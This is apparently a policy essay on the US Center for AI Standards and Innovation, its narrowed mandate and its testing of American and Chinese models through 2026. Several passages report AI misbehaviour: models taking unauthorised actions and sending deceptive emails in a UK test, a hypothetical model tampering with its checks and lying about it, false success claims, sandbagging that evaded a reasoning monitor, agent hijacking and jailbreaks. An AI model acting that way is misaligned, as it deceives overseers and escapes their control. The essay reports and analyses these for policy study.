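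The committee vote is still weak evidence that the new name won support for the center. A committee vote does not make a law, and much besides the name had changed by the summer of 2026. Models had become better at hacking, and Transformer attributed lawmakers' new interest in the center partly to alarm about that. The same members might have voted for the center if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute. The record fits the modest claim that the new name removed an obstacle for some Republicans better than it fits the claim that the name rescued the office.

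### Staff, money and results

The main reply to the continuity view is that a list of permitted tasks is little evidence of what an office can do with its staff and budget. Carson conceded much of this when he urged lawmakers to give CAISI "sufficient resources and authority". Axios had similarly written before the announcement that investment in NIST would be a better guide to the administration's priorities than a name.

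Transformer accepted that testing had continued but argued that the administration had "sidelined" the center. The White House removed a new director after four days, the center had a fraction of its British counterpart's budget, and nobody in government or industry had to act on its findings. These are serious weaknesses, but not all of them are evidence against continuity. AISI could not make anyone act on its findings either, and having a smaller budget than the British office does not show that the center has become weaker. To refute Carson, a critic would need to show that the center had lost staff, money, access or independence since January 2025, or had stopped producing the kind of tests that AISI produced.

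## The view that safety was narrowed to national security

Some observers accept that federal testing continued but think its purpose has narrowed. In their view, the government kept working on the AI dangers that count as threats to national security and dropped the rest. In 2026, officials also began deciding case by case how to handle the most capable models, whereas Biden had used a published rule.

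This view developed at Harvard in the weeks after Lutnick's announcement. In *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) called a security-based approach "well documented and measurable, but potentially narrow". They argued that safety implies a wider commitment to minimise harm, allow for long-term risks and prevent catastrophes.

### Safety and security

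Engineers usually use "security" for protection against people who intend harm, as when airports screen luggage, and "safety" for preventing harm from any cause, including accidents, as when airlines inspect engines. In AI policy, "security" can mean protecting an AI system from thieves and saboteurs or protecting the country from people who use AI against it, and Lutnick gave the center both jobs.

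The 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Misuse means deliberately using AI to cause harm. Malfunctions include loss of human control, and systemic risks include mass job losses. A national security office has an obvious reason to study misuse. It has reason to study malfunctions only if they could endanger the country, and little reason to study unemployment or unfair hiring software.

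Brad Carson, who had welcomed CAISI as a continuation of AISI, rejected a sharp division between safety and security. When Britain renamed its own institute in February 2025, he said, "We can't be secure when AI is unsafe" (MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*). Events in 2026 support his view for one kind of malfunction. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their AI agents had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). These incidents were both failures of control and cyberattacks, so even an office concerned only with cybersecurity would want to understand them. Carson's argument gives much less support to people worried about discrimination or lost jobs.

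### What counts as a demonstrable risk

The center focused on "demonstrable risks", a phrase quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), but the phrase left unclear what would count as demonstrating a risk. If a risk counted only after it had caused harm, most of the Commerce Department's own examples (hacking, and biological and chemical weapons) would not qualify.

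*Check Before Launch*, a paper from the think tank Third Way that argues for mandatory testing, described the catastrophic effects of frontier models as "still theoretical" but their capabilities, above all in hacking, as real. By this, Third Way presumably meant that a test could show a model doing something dangerous. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party used a similar standard when it wrote that the risk of AI helping terrorists to build biological weapons was "no longer hypothetical". Its evidence included a test of models' knowledge of virology.

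By that standard, deception by models is demonstrable too. The UK institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations when it tested the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026). The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The testers had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so the results are little evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But they show that the models could deceive people. The researchers could not fully explain why the models had turned from the test environment to real targets.

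A lasting loss of human control is harder to demonstrate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) stated that metrics for it "do not yet exist". Testers can check whether a model copies itself or evades a monitor, but they have no agreed way to estimate from the results how likely people are to lose control.

Discrimination, by contrast, is among the easiest risks to demonstrate, yet it is not in the center's mandate. A researcher can give a hiring program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race, then count how often the program prefers one to the other. Job losses are also missing from the mandate, though they too can be counted, at least in principle. The word "demonstrable" therefore can't account for everything the department left out. The requirement that a danger threaten national security narrowed the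 mandate more.

### A model that deceives its developer

Suppose an American company trains a model to repair software, using an automated check to decide whether each repair has worked. The model learns to alter the check instead of fixing the fault, reports success, and denies tampering when an engineer asks. The company has an agreement with the center and submits the model for testing before release. Would the center's mandate cover this behaviour?

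Lutnick's list of tasks left out this kind of danger, which Biden's 2023 order had named. The center's staff could still study it, since the department's three examples were not a complete list. They would also have a practical reason to, because a model that deceives its developer might also deceive its testers. If it did badly on a hacking test on purpose, for instance, its low score would not be evidence that it was harmless.

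The mandate would not oblige evaluators to look for deception in an American company's model, however. The case for looking would be much clearer if the company were Chinese, because Lutnick explicitly told the center to search adversaries' systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour.

The June 2026 executive order helps even less. It provides for a classified test to identify "covered frontier models", which developers are asked to share with the government before release. The test measures hacking ability, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains, so a deceptive model with modest hacking skills would not be covered.

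The closest match is a voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors to assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. A competent audit ought to catch the model in this example. But Trump called the accord only "morally binding", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, and the companies, not the center, would be responsible for the audits.

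Federal testers may therefore look for deception in an American model if their superiors want them to. This differs both from a ban on such work and from Biden's order, which named deception as a danger.

### Is a narrower focus better?

Carvão and colleagues thought the administration had ignored public opinion. They analysed 10,068 comments submitted to the White House as it prepared the AI Action Plan. Nearly 94% of civil society respondents focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of submissions from large technology companies supported accelerationism. People who answer a request for comments are not a representative sample, and the 94% figure combines safety with much broader concerns. The analysis is decent evidence that campaigners wanted more than security testing, but it does not show how many of them cared about loss of control.

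More concretely, they demanded that CAISI preserve long-term safety research. Defenders of a narrower focus can reply that a small office without legal powers needs results that sceptics will accept, and that a score on a hacking test is harder to dismiss than a forecast of human extinction. A limited programme also leaves less room for political meddling. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, preferred CAISI's voluntary evaluations to coercive powers that might let officials hold models "hostage for political concessions".

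By May 2026 Carvao, one of the Harvard critics, had accepted part of this defence. In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (2026), he called work on demonstrable risks "more pragmatic" than the prevailing talk of existential threats. He wrote that the best case for testing before release is that the public gains nothing if people discover a model's dangerous hacking abilities only after launch. He now objected mainly to how the government was making its decisions.

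The defence is persuasive about what to test this year but weaker about what to research, because somebody has to develop measures of loss of control before anyone can demonstrate the risk. If the center waits for good measures, it leaves that work to companies, universities and foreign institutes. A preference for measurable harm also doesn't justify dropping work on discrimination, which researchers already know how to measure.

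### Decisions in place of rules

Biden's reporting duty applied above a published threshold of computing power, so a developer could tell in advance whether it had to report. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency helps set the classified standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objected that no outside expert could catch a mistake. The White House also decided not to publish the framework for reviewing these models, and a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "national-security risk".

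Critics on both left and right saw this as making a company's obligations depend on what officials want at the time. The progressive Center for American Progress called the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime". It imagined officials giving the Republican Party early access to a powerful model while refusing the Democrats, or holding back one company's model while letting a rival release its own. It offered no evidence that either had happened, but the worry is that outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

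Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute reached a similar conclusion, though he had approved of the American position in Paris. He told Semafor that Trump's team seemed likely to produce something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's system. Senate Democrats called the administration's approach "unpredictable" (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

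There are good reasons to allow the government some discretion. If it published its hacking tests in full, developers could train models to pass them and hostile states could learn what American agencies look for. Models also change faster than Congress legislates. The Center for American Progress accepted that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the administration's action against Anthropic's models in June 2026 may have been legitimate, but it wanted mandatory disclosure, court review and a possible override by Congress. Carvao asked for statutory limits, clear standards, deadlines and a right of appeal. The government could adopt all of these safeguards and still keep the test questions secret.

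### Did Washington turn back towards safety in 2026?

In a variant of the third view, the narrowing was temporary. In May 2026 Axios described the White House as pivoting "toward safety" when the center signed testing agreements with three more developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, thought a reported White House plan to oversee testing before release "could be a significant pivot" (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). Carvao was more critical and saw a "course correction made under pressure" by a government that had spent a year dismantling Biden's arrangements.

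The administration had promised fewer barriers, but it was now asking to see models before their public release. This change came mostly from alarm about hacking, and the June order's test measures hacking ability. The government became more willing to intervene over one of the dangers it had still addressed in 2025, but it did not clearly return to those it had dropped. The September accord covered more ground, but Basu described it as making industry self-regulation official policy. The participants disagreed about what they had achieved. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

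Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), questioned whether the new review was voluntary and described it as a system of soft compliance, according to the Chinese business news service Yicai's report *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). She argued that once the White House decides a model threatens national security, its developer has no real room to refuse.

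The timing gives Ji some support. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit the release of its own. OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree, so the sequence does not prove that it acted out of fear. If Ji is right, "retreat" poorly describes what happened to federal power over AI developers, because Washington became more forceful about fewer dangers.

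### Where the three views part

The three views lead to different expectations about seven matters of fact.

| Question | If Washington repudiated safety | If the work continued | If safety was narrowed to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did federal staff keep testing American models, and for what? | Testing stopped or withered | They tested for the same dangers as before | They tested mainly for hacking and weapons |
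| What are the evaluations of Chinese models for? | Promoting American products | Measuring risk, as with American models | Finding threats from a rival state |
| Did agencies carry out the research that the AI Action Plan recommended? | Little of it | Most of it | The parts useful to defence and intelligence |
| What does the 2026 review of new models cover? | Too little to matter | The range of dangers AISI tested for | Hacking, with officials deciding case by case |
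| Is the center independent, funded and open? | It lost money and its voice | It is about as free and well funded as AISI was | Security officials direct it and keep results secret |
| Can anyone make binding rules for developers? | Nobody is left to do it | No less than before, apart from the reporting duty | Officials use security powers in place of general rules |
| Did the United States leave international safety work? | Yes | No, joint work goes on | It works with allies on security and resists wider rules |

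## Did the government keep testing American models?

Federal staff kept testing American models after Trump returned to office, and by May 2026 the center had agreements with five developers, up from two. It is harder to establish what they tested for. Much of the evidence comes from the developers' blog posts and from their system cards, the documents a company publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. Companies like to appear well tested, so their praise for the center is less reliable than their accounts of which tests took place. A company would gain little by inventing tests that a federal agency could deny.

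### From two agreements to five

The center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI dated from August 2024. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated the two older agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* did not specify which terms had changed. In 2024 NIST had expected evaluations to advance the "safe, secure and trustworthy" development of AI, whereas in 2026 it listed the purposes as information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and international competition.

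The renegotiated agreements still provide early access to models, and they also allow further assessment once a model is public. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, gave officials a pressing reason to want early access that spring. Anthropic confirmed that it was discussing the model with the government, MeriTalk reported.

### How an evaluation runs

An evaluation begins when a developer gives the center access to a model. For GPT-5.5, which OpenAI described in a system card in April 2026, the center received two checkpoints, or saved copies of the model. One was representative of the version OpenAI planned to launch, and the other refused fewer requests.

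Testers want a copy of the model with reduced or removed safeguards because a refusal hides ability. If a model declines to answer a question about virology, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model knew the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows how much refusals can affect a score. Astra scored 63% on 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical know-how behind biological threats. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The expert baseline was 80%, so whether Astra scored above or below the experts depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. NIST wrote that developers frequently give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers avoid most of this guesswork.

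The center's staff then combine automated tests with probing by specialists. In the hacking tests of GPT-5.5, the specialists used the launch version and, when it refused, switched to the more compliant copy. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings, which is useful for questions about weapons because a well-designed test might itself reveal a secret.

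Finally, the center gives its findings to the developer, who decides what to change. The testers may continue after release, when they can attack the finished version that the public uses.

In March 2026 the center began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Such methods could help when a company does not want to share its model and the government does not want to share its test questions.

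### What "more than 40" evaluations means

In its May 2026 announcement, NIST said the center had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is about two a month if the count began with the first agreements in August 2024, or nearly four a month if it began when Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025. Either rate is hard to reconcile with the prediction that testing would stop or dwindle.

But NIST did not say what it counted as one evaluation. A model that the center tested for both biology and hacking might count once or twice, and five successive versions of one safeguard might count five times. An afternoon of set questions and a month of attacks by specialists could each count as one. NIST also gave no breakdown by company, subject or date, so it's impossible to tell from the figure whether testing sped up or slowed down after January 2025. Nor did NIST say whether all the models were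 American. It gave the number directly after describing its agreements with developers, which suggests that it left out the center's evaluations of Chinese models.

Some of the evaluations covered state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased in May 2026. Nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's help, so at least some companies were still giving the center early access.

### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

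In July 2025, a few weeks after Lutnick's announcement, the center's staff examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a web browser and other software on a person's behalf. OpenAI gave them early access so they could learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released version. They found two previously unreported security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the flaws could in some circumstances have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems that the agent could reach during a session and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in.

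The staff thought at first that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more work, they built a demonstration attack that succeeded about half the time. They had used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search. They reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

AISI's 2024 evaluations had mostly measured what a model could do for someone with bad intentions. This time the center looked for ways an outsider could turn a product against its own user. OpenAI called this kind of work a preliminary step into a new domain. It led to a repair in a widely used product, a result that neither of the published 2024 evaluations documented. Users were still exposed to the flaws despite the center's early access, because the product was apparently already public when the staff found them.

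### Attacks on Anthropic's safeguards

On the same day, Anthropic described its own work with the center in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). American and British testers had attacked several versions of Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", a defence system that detects and blocks jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Some of this testing took place before the models' release. Anthropic launched Opus 4 in May 2025, so the center was doing this work when it was still called AISI and had only just avoided the threatened job cuts.

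Anthropic gave the testers far more access than a customer has. It shared prototypes of safeguards it had not yet deployed, versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, and internal documents on the safeguards' design and known weaknesses. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they attacked, and at critical stages they were in contact with Anthropic every day.

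The testers found a range of weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. One of these discoveries led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. UK AISI, the British institute, said such work was meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers strengthen their security.

Anthropic did not separate the American findings from the British ones, so outsiders cannot tell which ones the center made. OpenAI said the center worked on the security of ChatGPT Agent, while the UK institute tested safeguards against biological misuse and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. NIST attributed the improvements at both companies to the center's research and evaluations, which it had completed in partnership with the UK institute. OpenAI's account supports that claim for ChatGPT Agent, but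 outsiders cannot check it for Anthropic.

### GPT-5.5 in biology and hacking

The results for GPT-5.5 are the best evidence that the center was still measuring dangerous capabilities in 2026. OpenAI reported in the system card that the center had tested the model before release in the two areas that had been most prominent in AISI's work.

In biology, the center and other federal partners asked whether the model could give technical help to experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. They found no broad increase in this ability over a "helpful-only" version of GPT-5, one that tries to answer every request. This comparison doesn't show how dangerous GPT-5 already was, and it doesn't rule out gains in particular areas. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and found that the later one beat every human expert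 score on SecureBio's knowledge tests. OpenAI treated the model as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry and applied the corresponding safeguards.

The center found that GPT-5.5 outperformed earlier GPT models at hacking, both on a set of security challenges and on a test of finding software flaws. Specialists also tested the model by hand on tasks that included finding flaws, exploiting them and choosing targets, and saw only a "marginal increase" over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier coding model.

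The UK institute tested the same model with the same kind of access and reported numerical results. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% (±12.9 percentage points) of expert-level tasks when given five tries at each. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours, and two earlier OpenAI models had never completed it. The institute judged that the model might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once it had gained access to them.

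On its own, the American result could leave readers thinking that little had changed, an impression they might not get from the British one. The two results could well be compatible, since the teams used different tests and compared GPT-5.5 with different models. But outsiders can't tell, because the public version of the center's result included no scores.

AISI had been much more open in 2024, when it published detailed scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had also tested whether the model could improve other machine-learning models, an ability that could let AI systems speed up their own development. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI attributed only biology and hacking tests to the center and ran its own tests of whether the model could do AI research.

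### Fewer American results after June 2026

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the center to stop publishing reports on its evaluations of advanced models, according to *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (Miller, 2026). The center's results also became harder to find in developers' own documents, although British results continued to appear there.

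| Model and date of system card | Results from the center | Results from the UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Biology and hacking | Hacking and safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | No section of its own | Hacking, safeguards, alignment and monitorability |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | None in the section on hacking | Hacking |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None in the sections on biology and hacking | Monitorability |

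Alignment here means whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and monitorability means how well people can detect misbehaviour by watching what the model writes and does. In the July card, OpenAI still reported British results showing that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, completed the 32-step attack in seven of ten attempts, compared with two of ten for GPT-5.5 in the same round of testing.

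Cairncross's instruction cannot explain every gap in the table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, the day Miller reported the instruction, and Anthropic had probably settled most of its contents earlier. A missing section also doesn't prove that there was no test. Anthropic's separate account of its voluntary commitments lists the center among the organisations that have evaluated its models.

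There is also some direct evidence that federal staff tested GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company showed the government the models' capabilities before launch. In Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), a source said Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, though this doesn't show that they had. AlgeriaTech, relaying a report by The Next Web, stated that the center's technical staff had tested the model directly. This account is second-hand, but it fits the others.

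There is less evidence that the government tested GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026 OpenAI promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model, which it released on 3 September. The most likely explanation for the overall pattern is that federal testing continued and its results became secret. For Astra, the only evidence of this is OpenAI's promise and the absence of any sign that the center had stopped testing.

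### Other federal testers

The Energy Department is the best-documented federal participant outside the center. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, worked with Anthropic on a classifier for conversations about nuclear subjects. Anthropic said the government provided knowledge of nuclear weapons and the company provided the engineering. Staff at the department's national laboratories also helped. Anthropic then used the classifier on real conversations with Claude as part of its system for detecting misuse. Early data suggested that it worked well, and Anthropic planned to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

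Helping to build a safeguard is different from publishing an evaluation of what a model can do, but it may be more useful. A private company can't easily judge which questions about nuclear technology are dangerous, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, but NNSA's staff work with it every day.

Other agencies take part in the center's own evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts from across the government. NIST wrote in May 2026 that evaluators from other agencies "regularly provide feedback" through the taskforce. The biology tests of GPT-5.5 are one documented case of joint work, although OpenAI identified the participants only as "U.S. Government partners."

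The main public evidence about testing by the National Security Agency (NSA) is the June 2026 order, which requires the agency's director to apply a classified hacking test. The published results on American models come from the center. Classified NSA tests would leave little public trace, so the lack of published NSA results does not show whether the agency has begun testing.

### Deception, sabotage and loss of control

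Developers have said that the center tested hacking, chemical and biological capabilities, the security of AI agents, and the strength of safeguards. None has reported a test of whether an American model deceives people, sabotages work or might escape human control. Such tests could exist, since NIST did not disclose the subjects of its 40 or more evaluations, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that the center also examined "other national security-relevant domains", without naming them.

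Other organisations did publish work on these dangers. Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI systems, tested GPT-5.5 before release. On an impossible programming task, the model falsely claimed success in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. In 22% of samples, it also showed clear signs of suspecting that its behaviour was being tested. Apollo nevertheless found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than earlier models.

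A British government body, rather than an American one, was studying loss of control in America's most advanced models. The UK institute examined GPT-6 Astra and found abilities that could help the model evade monitoring, such as control over what it writes in its reasoning. The institute had limited time and did not test whether Astra could escape detection.

Even an office that tests only for weapons and hacking risks has to account for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test while appearing to try. Testing a copy of the model that refuses fewer requests does not solve that problem. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. The same monitor caught nearly all of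 GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Astra was following instructions, so the experiment does not show that it would sandbag by choice. But OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect sandbagging if the model tried it.

Neither of AISI's 2024 evaluations covered deception, so the center had no published tests of it to abandon. Developers have since credited the center with results in every subject AISI tested except software development, which included the tests of AI research. The prediction that testing would wither was therefore wrong, and the continuity view comes closest to describing the range of dangers tested. The bigger loss since 2024 is that the public can learn less from the tests.

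## Are the evaluations of Chinese models safety work?

The center published much more about Chinese models than about American ones after 2025. Between September 2025 and July 2026 it released at least five reports on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). The AI Action Plan had directed it to publish such evaluations. All the models were open-weight or soon would be, so the center could usually run them on its own servers without the developer's help.

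Some tests in these reports, such as those checking whether a model helps people write software exploits, would matter regardless of who built the model. Others mainly measured which country was ahead.

### DeepSeek in September 2025

The center began with three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports results from 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Some were public, and the center built others with universities and federal agencies.

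The best American model beat V3.1, the best DeepSeek model, on almost every benchmark, with the widest gaps in hacking and software engineering. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, V3.1 scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 74% (Ticong, *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, 2025). Despite DeepSeek's low prices, an American model cost 35% less to use on average for similar results. *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (Axios, 2025) identified that model as GPT-5-mini.

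The center also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI agent in something it reads, such as an email. Agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than agents running on American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

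Finally, the center asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's headline finding was that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The underlying rates were low, however. Ticong put V3.1 at 12% in Chinese and 5% in English, against 2% to 3% for the American models. The China Media Project (2025) offers outside support for part of this finding. It had already cited data showing that R1-0528 was the most tightly controlled model DeepSeek had released.

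Lutnick presented the evaluation as a victory. He said it showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

### Kimi, GLM and a second look at DeepSeek

The four later reports were narrower, and each covered a different mix of subjects.

| Models and date of report | American models compared | Capability and cost | Safeguards and hijacking | Party narratives |
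|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark; a similar American model cost 35% less | Much weaker | Four times as many as American models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1; no cost result | No result | 26% in Chinese, 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind; cheaper on 5 of 7 benchmarks | No result | No result |
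| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released six months earlier; no cost result | Mixed | No result |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | "Most cyber-capable U.S. models" | Well behind at hacking; no cost result | Did not block exploit development | No result |

Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot released it in November 2025. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 93.1% on a mathematics test, just above GPT-5's 91.8%, but 40% on Cybench, level with DeepSeek V3.1. When answering in Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, similar to DeepSeek's R1-0528. The testers had added questions since September, so these percentages can't be compared with the earlier ones.

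To estimate how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind the American frontier, CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance. Fitting this formula to all the results puts models on one scale even if they were given different tests. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were more than ten times V4's.

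CAISI also found that V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that met its criteria for a fair comparison of price and ability. Lutnick's department published this result, which was favorable to DeepSeek, seven months after his victory statement.

Of the evaluations of Chinese models, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers safety most extensively. It reports that the model refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests but never refused during ten exploit-development tasks that were not presented as malicious. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it. Automated attacks tailored to each model worked faster on GLM-5.2 than on the closed American models,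 but more slowly than on other open-weight models.

The center and the UK institute tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of how far a model can turn known browser flaws into working attacks. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that the top American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

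K3 did better in a simulated attack on a corporate network, the same 32-step exercise that the UK institute had used on GPT-5.5. It reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-protected targets. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

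### What 94% against 8% means

If someone sent each model 100 openly malicious requests, all using the same common jailbreak, R1-0528 would answer 94 at the reported rates, and a typical American model in the comparison would answer 8. That ratio of nearly 12 to 1 is unrelated to the "12 times" figure from the hijacking test.

The figure measures whether a model answers, not how much harm the answer could do. A model can comply but give useless or wrong instructions. CAISI partly addressed this in the GLM-5.2 report by also scoring how much relevant detail each answer contained. Jailbreaks often made that model's answers less detailed. The biology test still did not check whether the answers were accurate.

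The 8% also depends on which American models the center chose. All four in the DeepSeek evaluation came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which put more effort into safeguards than many developers, and none came from Google, Meta or xAI. If three hypothetical American models complied with 5%, 7% and 12% of requests, their average would be 8%. Adding a fourth that complied with 80% would raise the average to 26%, and the ratio of R1-0528's compliance rate to the American average would fall from nearly 12 to less than 4.

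The choice of Chinese model matters just as much, because two versions of one company's model can differ more than some national averages do. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), which used different requests and attacks, jailbreaks worked 45.33% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale but only 9.60% on the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2.

Finally, the result depends on how people run the model. American companies serve their closed models from their own computers and can add filters, such as Anthropic's classifiers. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself, without any filters that DeepSeek might apply to its own service. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI said it tested the safeguards of American models as the public uses them, with the companies' filters on, and tested Chinese models as a person would run them at home. It warned that the Chinese companies' own services might give different results,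 especially on security and safeguards.

This comparison is the right one for a hospital or a criminal deciding whether to download a model, since neither would get the developer's filters. It is a poor guide to how carefully DeepSeek trained its model compared with OpenAI, because it compares a model without filters to one with them. A fairer test of training would compare R1-0528 with gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, with no added filters on either. The center evaluated gpt-oss, but NIST's summary gave only one American figure for jailbreaks, with no separate figure for gpt-oss.

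Even a perfect score would be weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because someone with the weights can remove the model's tendency to refuse. CAISI therefore described its results for open-weight models as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse them.

### Disputes over the measurements

The most useful technical criticism came from Nathan Lambert and Florian Brand, who follow open models in the newsletter Interconnects. In *Latest open artifacts (#15)* (2025), they found that most of the center's DeepSeek scores on question-and-answer tests were close to DeepSeek's own figures. But they concluded that the center's scores were much too low on an important benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, which is widely used to test how well models fix real software. They blamed a weak harness, the software through which a model takes actions.

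The center later acknowledged that it tended to get lower SWE-bench scores than other evaluators, probably because of differences in prompts, software and budgets. It also reported that it had given American models the same agent software and token budgets as the others. That is a reasonable answer if plain agent software lowers every model's score equally, but it is less convincing if some developers train their models to work with particular tools.

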